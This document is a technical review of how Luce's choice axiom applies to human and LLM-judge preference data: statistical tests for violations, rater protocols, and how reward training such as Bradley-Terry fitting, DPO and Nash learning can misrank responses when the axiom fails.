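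*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports how often thirteen models chose the response they had scored higher when they compared two responses directly. GPT-5-Chat had the highest rates, at 77.7% on easy questions and 41.5% on hard ones, where the responses were similar in quality. The lowest rate on hard questions was 20.2%. Without ties in either format, a judge whose scores were unrelated to its comparisons would still match half the time, so the rates on hard questions are probably this low because many scores tied.

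The same study has better evidence that judgements depend on what is being compared. When a judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair, the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent order fell by 11%. This suggests that, without fixed criteria, the judge had applied different standards to different pairs. Luce's axiom does not allow this if the differing standards shift the odds of choosing one option over another.

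#### Human ratings and human choices

To compare formats, Bansal and colleagues had people and GPT-3.5 rate single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose the better of two responses or call them equal.

| What the two formats gave | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

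The paper's main finding is that the formats disagree about 60% of the time, but most of those disagreements involve a tie. Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, and rounding can't explain these reversals.

These disagreements could still come from noise. Birnbaum's formula implies that two independent judgements that each pick the wrong response 22% of the time will disagree in 34% of cases, even if the format has no effect. The human figures also mix the effect of format with differences between people, because one group of 13 annotators gave the ratings and another 13 made the choices. Responses with conflicting verdicts tended to be closer in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such close pairs dominate most measures of inconsistency but often matter least for recovering the overall ranking.

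Another check kept the seven-point scale and changed only whether the judge saw the responses separately or together. The joint and separate ratings disagreed on the order of 58% of 500 pairs, counting ties as before. Since the judge gave scores both times, a difference between scoring and choosing can't explain the result. But without repeated ratings in each format, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from seeing the other response and how much from ordinary inconsistency.

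#### Does the format affect training?

The format can change which responses developers train on. For each format, Gondara and colleagues used one judge's scores to select the best tenth of their prompts, with one response for each prompt. On average, only 2% of the examples selected by either of two formats were selected by both, compared with roughly 1% for random selection. Random choices between tied responses explain part of the low overlap. The models trained on the different selections still performed about equally well, although the experiment could have missed differences of a few percentage points.

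Bansal and colleagues found a larger difference when they used reward models to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with those of a reference model, a reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. Training on choices therefore had an advantage only when people also judged the results by choosing.

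## How many judgements a test needs and how to design one

A log-odds shift of 0.2 nats, about the size of the mismatch between sibling models on Chatbot Arena, turns an even split into only 55–45. A few dozen votes are too few to detect a change that small, so researchers need to calculate how many judgements the test requires before collecting any.

### Counting the choices for one comparison

Suppose x judges choose a and y choose b. The sampling variance of the log-odds, ln(x/y), is about 1/x + 1/y. If n judges in total choose either a or b and split almost evenly, the variance is about 4/n. A shift is the difference between the log-odds from two separate groups, so with n such choices in each group its variance is about 8/n.

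A test at the 5% level reports a shift when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time (80% power), the true shift D has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, which gives

n = 8 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / D², or about 63/D².

When the odds are uneven, the 8 becomes 2/[p(1 − p)], where p is a's share of the choices between a and b.

| True shift (nats) | Even odds | Odds of 3 to 1 | Odds of 9 to 1 |
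|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,280 | 8,370 | 17,440 |
| 0.2 | 1,570 | 2,090 | 4,360 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 335 | 700 |

The test needs 1,570 choices of a or b from each choice set. If the added option takes a third of the votes, 2,355 judges must see the set of three to produce that many. Luce made a rough calculation in 1959 and, as Seshadri and Ugander recount, also arrived at a figure in the thousands.

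Testing the product rule takes more votes for a mismatch of the same size, because the errors of three log-odds add up. Near even odds, detecting a mismatch of 0.2 nats takes about 2,355 votes on each of the three pairs. Large mismatches need far fewer votes. About 65 per pair would detect the mismatch of 1.29 nats in the earlier example with rates of 70%, 70% and 60%.

Pooling votes over many prompts to reach these numbers can hide most of the effect. Suppose the log-odds of a over b are 2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half, and an added option raises the log-odds by 0.5 on every prompt. The pooled share of a rises from 50% to 55.3%, a shift of only 0.21 nats. Detecting this shift takes more than five times as many votes as detecting the true shift of 0.5 nats.

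Shifts in opposite directions cancel out. One can avoid this by estimating a shift for each prompt, squaring it and subtracting the part due to noise, as the Jev researchers did. With 100 prompts and nearly even odds, detecting a typical shift of 0.2 nats takes about 80 choices of a or b per prompt in each set, or 16,000 in all. With 400 prompts, it takes about 38 per prompt in each set, or 30,000 in all. Quadrupling the number of prompts therefore roughly doubles the total number of choices needed.

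### Testing many choice sets at once

Seshadri and Ugander proved that the number of judgements needed to test the axiom in general depends on a similar square root. They define d as the sum of the sizes of all the choice sets under test. This is the number of different results a single judgement could have, such as "b, chosen from a, b and c".

Their bound applies to the worst case. Every test will miss some violation too often unless the number of choices is at least proportional to √d/ε², apart from factors that depend on how the sets overlap. Here ε is the size of the violation, measured as the largest gap between the probability of any event and the probability that the closest Luce model gives it.

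| Choice sets tested | d for 10 options | √d | d for 20 options | √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 90 | 9.5 | 380 | 19.5 |
| All pairs and triples | 450 | 21 | 3,800 | 62 |
| All sets of two or more | 5,110 | 71 | 10,485,740 | 3,238 |

The square roots show how quickly the required number of votes grows, but they don't give the number itself, because the bound also contains an unknown constant and ε. Going from 10 to 20 options multiplies the requirement by 2 for pairs, by 3 for pairs and triples together, and by about 45 for all sets.

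The proof begins with judges who choose at random, then shifts their choice probabilities slightly around loops of options. In the simplest loop, a becomes slightly more likely to beat b, b to beat c, and c to beat a. Every option still wins as often as before, so the best-fitting scale doesn't change. The researcher doesn't know in which of the two directions each loop is shifted, so a single vote for a over b is uninformative. Only repeats of the same result provide evidence. As with shared birthdays in a crowd, repeats become likely once the number of votes approaches the square root of the number of possible results.

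The bound is a minimum, and no known general test reaches it. The obvious general method estimates every choice probability separately and compares the fit with that of Luce's model. This method needs a number of choices proportional to d itself, which is millions of choices for 20 options.

Restricting the test to pairs and triples makes it feasible because it leaves fewer sets in which a violation could occur. Passing the test doesn't show that the axiom holds for larger sets, but this matters little to a developer who only ever shows raters two or three responses at a time.

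Seshadri and Ugander also suggest a design for researchers who can collect few votes, in which judges compare each option only with its two neighbours in a ring. Their bound for this design doesn't grow with the number of options. But the ring tests a single equation, that the odds around it multiply to 1, and its power depends on how the violation is spread across the pairs. With ten options, about 13 votes per pair are enough if every pair in the ring is off by 0.5 nats in the same direction, but about 1,260 are needed if only one pair is off by that much.

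### Tests from econometrics

Economists have tested the axiom since the 1970s on data such as commuters' choices of transport. They call Luce's model "multinomial logit" and usually calculate an option's utility from attributes such as cost and travel time, with weights estimated from the choices.

In 1977, Daniel McFadden, Kenneth Train and William Tye proposed estimating the weights twice, first from everyone's choices and then after deleting one option and everybody who chose it. Under Luce's axiom, the remaining people chose among the remaining options as if the deleted one had never existed, so the two sets of weights should agree apart from sampling error.

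The original test compared how well each set of weights predicted the remaining choices. Because the same people contributed to both estimates, the test was biased even in large samples. In *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (1984), Hausman and McFadden instead scaled the squared difference between the two sets of weights by the estimated variance of that difference. Small and Hsiao (1985) dealt with the bias by splitting the sample at random before estimating.

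The Hausman-McFadden statistic should follow a chi-squared distribution, which is never negative, but on real data the statistic is sometimes negative. *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (2011) attributes this to an incorrect variance formula, which can make even positive values misleading, and shows that a corrected formula works well in small samples. The result of the Small-Hsiao test can change depending on how the data are randomly split. On a mailing list for users of the Stata statistics software, Daniel (2004) warned against trying new splits until the test no longer rejects the axiom.

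Simulations, in which the researcher knows whether the axiom holds, exposed the larger problem that many of these tests are unreliable. Fry and Harris (1996), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Property*, tried six tests. Most of the tests that work by deleting options had very inaccurate false-alarm rates in small samples and little power to detect real violations. Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, simulated the three best-known tests. These often rejected the axiom when the data satisfied it, even in extremely large samples, and often accepted it when the data violated it. Cheng and Long concluded that such tests are "unsatisfactory for applied work" (quoted by Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company). The case against the Small-Hsiao test is less settled, because other simulations found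 its false-alarm rate accurate.

A more basic objection for preference data is that judges never see the smaller choice set in the usual application. Suppose 100 judges choose among A, B and C, and split 50, 30 and 20. Deleting C and the 20 judges who chose it leaves 50 and 30, so the odds of A over B stay the same whatever those 20 judges would have chosen without C. The test can find a violation only if the utilities are calculated from attributes, and the result then depends on whether the researcher chose the right attributes and formula. Showing some judges only A and B avoids these problems, and the comparison then needs only the simple calculation above.

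### Tests for pairwise votes

Newer tests for pairwise choices compare observed win rates with those a single scale predicts. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) first estimates each option's strength using a random walk between options, which moves more often towards options that beat the current one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of time the walk spends at an option is proportional to that option's strength.

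If p(ab) is the probability that a beats b, the model requires

[v(a) + v(b)] × p(ab) − v(a) = 0.

The test statistic T adds up the squares of these gaps over all pairs. The square of an observed win rate is, on average, higher than the square of the true rate. With two votes between equal options, for example, it averages 0.375, although the true value is 0.25. Makur and Singh therefore replace the squared win rate with w(w − 1)/[k(k − 1)], where a wins w of k votes. With two votes, this equals 1 if a wins both and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25.

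The theory assumes that votes are independent, that no result is nearly certain, and that the comparisons form a well-connected set in which every option appears about equally often. If judges compare all pairs, the smallest violation the test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), for n options with k votes per pair, and no other test can improve on that rate. A hundred options with two votes per pair (9,900 votes in total) are about as sensitive as ten options with twenty votes per pair (900 in total).

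The theory doesn't give the exact cutoff for T, so Makur and Singh offer two ways to find it. One is to simulate votes from many Bradley-Terry models and take the value that T exceeds 5% of the time. The other is to shuffle the real votes by finding a cycle, such as a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, and reversing all three results. This works because cycles are equally common in both directions under the Bradley-Terry model.

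When the test was applied to cricket, results between eight national teams from 1999 to 2017 violated the model over most of the periods tested, partly because of home advantage. American football results fitted the model well over a few seasons but not over many, perhaps because the teams' strengths changed. Preference data can have similar problems. Raters may favour an answer because of its position, much as a team benefits from playing at home, and votes collected over a long time may come from different raters working to different guidelines.

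Singh and Davidov designed their test for numerical results, such as winning margins. They fit one score per item by least squares. For each pair, they square the difference between the average margin and the gap between the two scores, then weight it by the pair's number of comparisons. The sum over all pairs measures the cyclic part described earlier. The test mainly assumes that errors are independent and have equal variance. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two built-in cycles, it found the violation in 82% of runs. The traditional count of circular triples found it in 8%, hardly more than the 5% false-alarm rate.

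The test rejected a single scale in each of nine seasons of US professional basketball. The p-value was 0.045 for 2023–24 and below 0.001 for every other season. But the teams involved in cycles changed a lot from year to year. A team in a cycle had a 51% chance of being in one the next season, compared with 39% for other teams. This counts against stable rock-paper-scissors relationships as the main explanation for the rejections.

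Singh and Davidov also sketch a version for wins and losses, though they don't consider it fully satisfactory because it ignores the special character of yes-or-no data. Dividing each squared gap between observed and predicted win rates by its binomial variance gives the chi-squared statistic, which works well with many votes per pair. In the 70–70–60 example, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts 60.3%, 60.3% and 69.7%. If 100 judges vote on each pair, the statistic is 12.4, above the 5% cutoff of 3.84. With 20 votes per pair and the same rates, it would be 2.5, and the violation would go undetected.

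### Comparing Luce's model with a richer one

A nested-model test fits Luce's model and a larger model that contains it as a special case. If the extra terms improve the predictions by more than chance would, the test rejects the axiom. This approach concentrates statistical power on the violations the larger model can represent, but it cannot detect any others.

DeepHalo, a recent neural network from Zhang and colleagues, adds terms for the other options present and reduces to Luce's model when those terms are zero. The individual terms have no unique values, because only differences in utility affect the choices. The data do determine how much an added option changes the utility gap between two others, which is the log-odds shift. In Zhang and colleagues' invented drinks market, Coke and 7-Up each have 50% until Pepsi arrives, after which Coke has 1% and 7-Up still has 50%. This shifts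 the log-odds of Coke over 7-Up by −3.9 nats.

The table compares the models on five sets of real choices by their average loss on held-out data. The loss for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen option.

| Choices | Luce's model | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| San Francisco, shopping trips | 1.726 | 1.526 |
| San Francisco, work trips | 0.948 | 0.807 |
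| London, all trips | 0.864 | 0.643 |
| Expedia hotel searches | 2.624 | 2.526 |

DeepHalo performs best in every comparison, but not all of its gain counts against the axiom. On the London trips, TasteNet reached 0.700. It lets tastes differ between people but leaves each person's utilities unaffected by the other options, so about three-quarters of the improvement required no context terms. A fair test compares the same flexible model with and without its context terms.

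Observational data can also mislead because different people face different choice sets. For example, most people who can choose to drive own cars, and their odds of choosing one option over another may differ from other people's even if no one's odds depend on the choice set. Assigning choice sets at random rules out this explanation for a difference in odds.

On the San Francisco shopping trip data, a version of DeepHalo limited to the effects of one or two other options fitted almost as well as the full model, with a training loss of 1.534 compared with 1.533. This offers some support for concentrating on small choice sets when designing a test.

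### Datasets with one label per pair

Many preference datasets can't support any of these tests as they stand, because they have only one label for each pair of responses. A single vote gives observed odds of zero or infinity. If a model predicts an even split, the squared gap between its prediction and the vote is 0.25 whichever response wins, so the gap can't show how well the model fits. Makur and Singh's statistic excludes pairs with only one vote, so adding more of them doesn't help.

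Singh and Davidov can work with a single numerical comparison per pair, but only if they have extra information, such as the variance of the noise or a list of items suspected of forming cycles. Even when six suspected items were listed and half of all pairs were compared once, their test found the cycles in only 42–55% of simulations.

The alternative is to pool different pairs. Pooling by the model that wrote each response, as on Chatbot Arena, tests whether models, rather than individual responses, fit a single scale. A developer could also pool by predicted reward gap, for instance by collecting 1,000 pairs in which the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred. The observed share would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so a result of 65% would clearly show a misfit, but the cause might be the reward model's network rather than the assumption of a single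 scale. A result of 70% could also be an average of pairs with true rates of 60% and 80%.

A better check is to group the pairs by something that shouldn't matter under the axiom, such as how similar the two responses are. If votes between near-paraphrases are more lopsided than their reward gaps predict, as votes between sibling models were, a single scale with independent noise can't explain them.

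New labels would settle more. With 19,500 of them, a developer could label 19,500 different pairs once each, or take three responses to each of 100 prompts and collect 65 labels on each of the 300 resulting pairs. The first option is probably better for training a reward model, but only the second can test the product rule on each prompt separately.

### A protocol for human raters

The following design tests the effect of added options on chatbot responses, using the numbers calculated above.

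1. **Responses.** Choose 100 prompts with two responses each, a and b, that a pilot group splits no more unevenly than 70–30. Discard the pilot votes. Pairs chosen for looking close will tend to look less close in fresh votes, and counting the old ones would mix this effect with the shift.
2. **Choice sets.** Prepare three for each prompt: a and b alone, a and b with a clone, and a and b with an answer to some unrelated question. The clone should paraphrase b on half of the prompts and a on the other half.
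3. **Numbers.** Aim for 80 choices of a or b per set. If the clone takes a quarter of the votes, its set needs 107 raters, which brings the total to about 270 per prompt. A panel of 270 people can supply this if each judges every prompt once, in a randomly assigned set.
4. **Order.** Shuffle the responses for every rater and record the order. Estimate the log-odds separately with a before b and b before a, then average the two.
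5. **Repeats.** Show each rater ten of the prompts a second time, in the same set but after many unrelated trials. The share of changed answers helps to separate inconsistent raters from raters who disagree.
6. **Rater identity.** Keep an anonymous code for each rater. Votes by one person are not fully independent, so calculate the margins of error by resampling whole raters instead of single votes.

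The threshold and the main comparison have to be chosen before the votes are collected. Under a reasonable rule, the result counts as a violation if the typical shift, after subtracting noise, is significantly above zero at the 5% level. It counts as a pass only if the whole confidence interval lies below a tolerance such as 0.2 nats. Anything else is inconclusive. Passing needs a separate condition because a small study will usually find no significant shift even when there is one. For a single pair of responses at even odds, showing that the shift is smaller than 0.2 nats takes about 1,710 choices of a or b per set, slightly more than detecting a shift of that size.

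Adding the clone should cause a large shift if similar responses divide their supporters. The unrelated answer tests regularity, because almost nobody should choose it.

### The same test on a model

A language-model judge can use the same prompts and choice sets, but the number of judgements needed is different. If the model's probability for each answer is available, one call gives the log-odds directly, with no sampling error from votes. Two responses can appear in two orders and three responses in six, so one prompt takes 14 calls, or 28 if each call is repeated to estimate the remaining noise. With repeats, a hundred prompts take 2,800 calls.

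If the model returns only its answers, the researcher needs the same 80 choices per set as with people, or about 27,000 calls. Each call should start a new conversation and label the responses with newly drawn random letters, and the temperature and model version must stay the same throughout the test. Each model needs its own analysis, because pooling several models would create a mixture of orderings even if each model satisfied the axiom.

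Using models instead of people also makes it possible to check the test itself. A reward model that scores each response separately has a true shift of exactly zero, so the same code should show no shift for it. A simulated judge with a known shift of 0.2 nats should fail the test in about 80% of runs. If either result is wrong, the test is faulty.

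## What reward training learns when the axiom is false

A reward model trained on labels that violate Luce's axiom still gives every response a score, and developers train the chatbot to earn high scores. The violation often does little harm, but it can lead the model to give the less popular answer the higher score, even with unlimited data and honest, careful judges.

### How a 60% majority can lose

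Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and everyone is indifferent between answers of the kind they prefer. Xu and colleagues use this case to show that the number of responses shown can reverse which kind gets the higher fitted reward. When people compare one answer of each kind, the majority's answer wins 60% of the time, and the reward model gives it a reward higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

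Now suppose the same people, with the same tastes, choose from three answers, two of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. The majority splits its choices, so its two answers get 30% each and the minority's answer gets 40%. To reproduce these shares with one score per answer, the model must score the minority's answer higher than each of the others by ln(40/30), or 0.29.

The next stage of training enlarges the error. In the standard method, the ideal chatbot multiplies each response's original probability by e^(kr), where r is the reward and k is how heavily the developers weight it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a small gap in reward can move a lot of probability. A gap of 0.29 predicts votes of only 57 to 43, but if k is 10 and the two answers start out equally likely, the chatbot gives the minority's answer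 about 95% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also prove a general condition for the reversal. The majority's kind of answer gets the higher reward only if, in choice sets that contain both kinds, people choose it more often than they would by picking at random. In a mixed pair, a random pick is the majority's kind half the time, so any majority is enough. In larger sets, the threshold depends on how often the chatbot writes each kind. The table is for a chatbot that writes the majority's kind 80% of the time.

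| Responses in each choice set | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the majority's kind needs to get the higher reward | 50% | 60% | 66% | 76% | 80% |

If 60% of people prefer one kind of response, that kind ties when people see three responses and loses when they see four. The better the chatbot already is at writing what most people want, the more support that kind needs to win. Direct preference optimisation fails in the same way because its loss function has the same solution.

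Some other methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, for example, treats the chatbot's probability of writing a response as that response's strength. Suppose the majority prefers one kind of answer, with 10 possible versions, and the minority prefers another, with 100. To match votes of 60 to 40, each majority answer must be 1.5 times as likely as each minority answer. The total weights are then 15 and 100, so the chatbot writes the majority's kind only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since a thousand-word answer can be worded in many more ways than a ten-word one.

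### The experiment with four responses

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction in 2023 with a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Every response answered the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. One training set had 800 pairs, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The other had 800 sets of four, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

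GPT-4 also stood in for the human annotators. For 30% of the choices, the researchers asked it to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer, and for the other 70%, as someone who wanted to learn more. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time from both kinds of set.

In the sets of four, each GPT-4 response gets 0.7/3, or 23%, of the choices and the GPT-3.5 response gets 30%, so the fitted reward should put GPT-3.5 ahead by ln(0.30/0.233), or 0.25 nats. To satisfy Luce's axiom, the three GPT-4 responses together would have needed 87.5% of the choices instead of 70%. The log-odds of any one GPT-4 response over the GPT-3.5 response are 1.10 nats lower than the axiom requires.

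As predicted, the reward model trained on pairs agreed with the simulated annotators on about 70% of 1,000 new pairs, while the one trained on sets of four agreed on less than 50%. The second model did worse because it tended to give GPT-3.5's responses the higher reward.

The experiment used simulated annotators and models that are now very old. The published results cover one prompt, though the researchers report similar results for others. A stronger reward model would not help, because the closer it came to reproducing the shares of 23% and 30%, the more reliably it would rank the responses in the wrong order.

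Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert choices from larger sets into pairs. This doesn't help if people only pick a favourite, as users of image generators usually do. In the 60–40 case with three answers, if a developer records the chosen answer as beating each of the others, each majority answer beats the minority's in 30% of choices and loses to it in 40%, so the fitted gap is again 0.29 in favour of the minority. Full rankings solve the problem, because 60% of people place both majority answers above the minority's.

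### What pairwise fitting recovers

Pairs can violate the axiom too. Training then finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, giving more weight, as an earlier section noted, to pairs that judges compared more often. Pukdee and colleagues derive the measure of closeness. If p is the true rate at which a beats b, and q is the rate the model predicts, the error for that pair is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

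Statisticians call this the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 75% of the time and a beats c 60% of the time. The product rule would require a to beat c 82% of the time, so no single scale fits all three rates. The table shows the best fit when judges compare all three pairs equally often, and when they compare each pair that includes c twice as often as they compare a with b.

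| | Votes | Fit, equal numbers | Fit, twice as many with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 51.7% | 47.3% |
| a over c | 60% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| b over c | 75% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| Highest reward | – | a, by 0.07 | b, by 0.11 |

The choice rates are the same in both cases, but the top response differs. When the axiom is false, what the reward means depends partly on which pairs are sent to annotators.

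Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. Here a would come first with either set of comparisons, but the developer would no longer know that b's win over c was larger than a's.

### Why the rewards follow average win rates

When judges compare every pair of responses equally often, the response with the higher average win rate against all the others gets the higher fitted reward. The Borda count, a voting rule, would rank the responses in the same order.

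The proof takes two steps. The training loss is lowest where a small change in any reward makes no difference, so its derivative with respect to each u(a) is zero:

sum over b of [σ(u(a) − u(b)) − p(ab)] = 0.

Each response's predicted win rates must therefore have the same sum as its actual win rates. In the table's first fit, a's predicted rates of 51.7% and 68.3% add up to 120%, as do its two actual rates of 60%.

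For the second step, count a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, which adds one half to both totals. The predicted total for any response is then F(u), where

F(t) = sum of σ(t − u(b)) over all responses b.

F is the same function for every response and rises with t, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher total.

Halpern and colleagues trace the first step to Zermelo's work on chess. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judges' answers but that the reward model can't see, such as who is judging. They show that training averages over hidden context by Borda count.

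When the axiom is false, reward training can give the top reward to a response that loses a majority vote. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green, so blue beats both red and green by three votes to two. But if each colour gets one point whenever a voter ranks it above another, red has 7 points, blue has 6 and green has 2. The fitted rewards follow the same order, with 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and zero for green.

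The same example shows why two papers that seem to contradict each other are both right. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) states that many reward modelling techniques assume independence of irrelevant alternatives. *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgements about humanitarian aid, objects that the Borda count behind reward training violates that condition. The first paper refers to Luce's version of the condition, which any list of rewards satisfies, and the second refers to Arrow's. Moving green to the bottom of the first two ballots shows the violation of Arrow's version.

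| Ballots | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two voters: red, green, blue. Three voters: blue, red, green | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Two voters: red, blue, green. Three voters: blue, red, green | 7 | 8 | 0 |

No voter has changed their mind about red and blue, but blue now has more points than red. The table also shows how annotators could manipulate a reward model. If the second set of ballots is sincere, the two people who like red best can make it win by pretending to prefer green to blue. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

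The Borda result assumes that training can set each response's reward independently. A response that every judge prefers to another then always gets the higher reward. A real reward model uses one network for all responses, which can cause worse errors. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) reports that the guarantee no longer holds if the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights apply to every comparison, so the comparisons that affect the total loss most can force the wrong order on a pair that everyone agrees about.

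### Near-duplicate responses

A chatbot's responses to a prompt often include several versions of the same answer. These extra versions can change the rewards fitted to pairwise votes when Luce's axiom is false, but not when it holds.

Suppose the example with a, b and c also includes an exact copy of c. Judges split evenly between c and the copy, and treat the two alike in every other comparison. If judges compare all pairs equally often, c used to be involved in half of the comparisons that a and b each had with other responses, and now c or its copy is involved in two-thirds. This has the same effect as doubling the comparisons with c, so b overtakes a even though the copy adds no information about people's preferences.

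Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove that standard training has this weakness in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). They call a method robust to approximate clones if the change in every reward from adding a response shrinks to zero as the added response gets closer to an existing one. Their fix gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In the example, giving c and its copy each half of c's original weight would restore the original rewards exactly.

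To calculate the weights, the method represents each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response. For example, if the space is a square and three responses lie at its corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9,1) changes the weights to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025, and the near-copy gets 0.395. The third response and its near-copy together have 0.42, close to the original 0.375. The near-copy has most of that weight because it lies on the side facing the rest of the square.

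The researchers also had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris that emphasised food, art or romance, and simulate three types of annotator with different interests. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward at first, but gave art the highest after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions. The weighted version gave nearly the same rewards both times.

Procaccia and colleagues caution that this case study doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not fall into such distinct groups. The repair also depends on how the developer measures similarity. If two answers score as similar because they share a style, the method will treat them as near-copies even when they give opposite advice.

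### What the votes leave out

Rewards can also mislead when judges care about a question to different degrees. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that asks its users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are better off and find the information slightly annoying, so they lose 1 unit of utility each, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Including the information raises average utility by 1.2 units, but 80% of users prefer to leave it out, so the reward model gives including it a lower score.

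This doesn't require a violation of Luce's axiom, because two rewards can reproduce a single 80-to-20 vote. *AnyRank* (2026) gives a similar example, in which control policies are ranked by how much of a task they complete. One policy completes the whole task 70% of the time and none of it otherwise, so it averages 70%. Another always completes 80% or 90% of the task and averages 85%. The first policy wins 70% of head-to-head comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks it higher however much data it has.

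Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effects of hidden context in real training data. They used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training labels | Jailbreaks where the harmful response scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels |
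|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one reward per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious score from a distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful response higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. The researchers attribute this to the Borda count, but we would expect almost any way of averaging the two standards to give an intermediate result.

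The last row shows their remedy, distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of one. A response that is very helpful but harmful gets a wide range. The researchers then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises responses that do badly on either helpfulness or harmlessness. Most of the benefit came from this scoring method. Without it, the same model scored the harmful response higher on 32.1% of the jailbreaks, more than the ordinary reward model did.

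### Why pairwise training often works anyway

Xu and colleagues write that the flaw is "not pronounced" when developers train on pairs in the usual way. In their 60–40 case, training on pairs gives the right order whatever mix of answers the chatbot produces.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the fitted rewards rank responses by average utility if the judges' departures from those averages are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That distribution doesn't have to be Gumbel, so the result covers judges with normal noise, who violate Luce's axiom. In the earlier example of such judges, the fitted model also predicted the votes closely.

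The proof doesn't cover judges whose tastes for similar responses rise and fall together, or people with opposing values. A developer therefore needs to know why the axiom fails. If the only problem is that the noise has a different distribution from the one the model assumes, the order of the rewards should still be correct. If the failure comes from disagreement between people or from near-duplicate responses, the order can depend on which responses the developer included.

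### Methods without a single reward

Developers can also use a general preference model instead of assigning one reward to each response. The model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a judge would prefer the first. It can represent cycles and mismatched odds because it doesn't have to derive every probability from the difference between two rewards.

Such a model doesn't identify the best response, so the chatbot needs a different training goal. Nash learning from human feedback aims for a chatbot whose responses would win at least half the time against those of any rival chatbot. For a fixed list of responses, and without a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that can return a set of probabilities instead of one winner. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks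 it. If the list has three responses that beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, each gets a third of the probability.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared standard training with a version based on maximal lotteries by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour. They used 2,048 comparisons from simulated voters. When the only options were red and blue, both methods produced a model that answered blue, which three of the five types of voter preferred. When green was included, the model from standard training almost always answered red, while the model from the lottery version still answered blue. When the preferences formed a cycle, the model from standard training settled on one arbitrary colour, while the other gave each colour about a third of the time. The results confirm the theory in a case with three one-word answers, which is much simpler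 than ordinary chatbot training.

There are also guarantees about average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that each user votes by a personal Bradley-Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1, multiplied by a factor β that sets how sharply votes respond to them. It then compares the best achievable average utility with the average utility after training, as a ratio. For large β, the worst-case ratio is about β/2 for Nash learning, and no method that uses only such votes can guarantee a lower one. For standard training it is at least about β. With a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, the worst-case ratio for standard training can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on which pairs people compare. These worst-case results don't show how much utility a typical chatbot loses.

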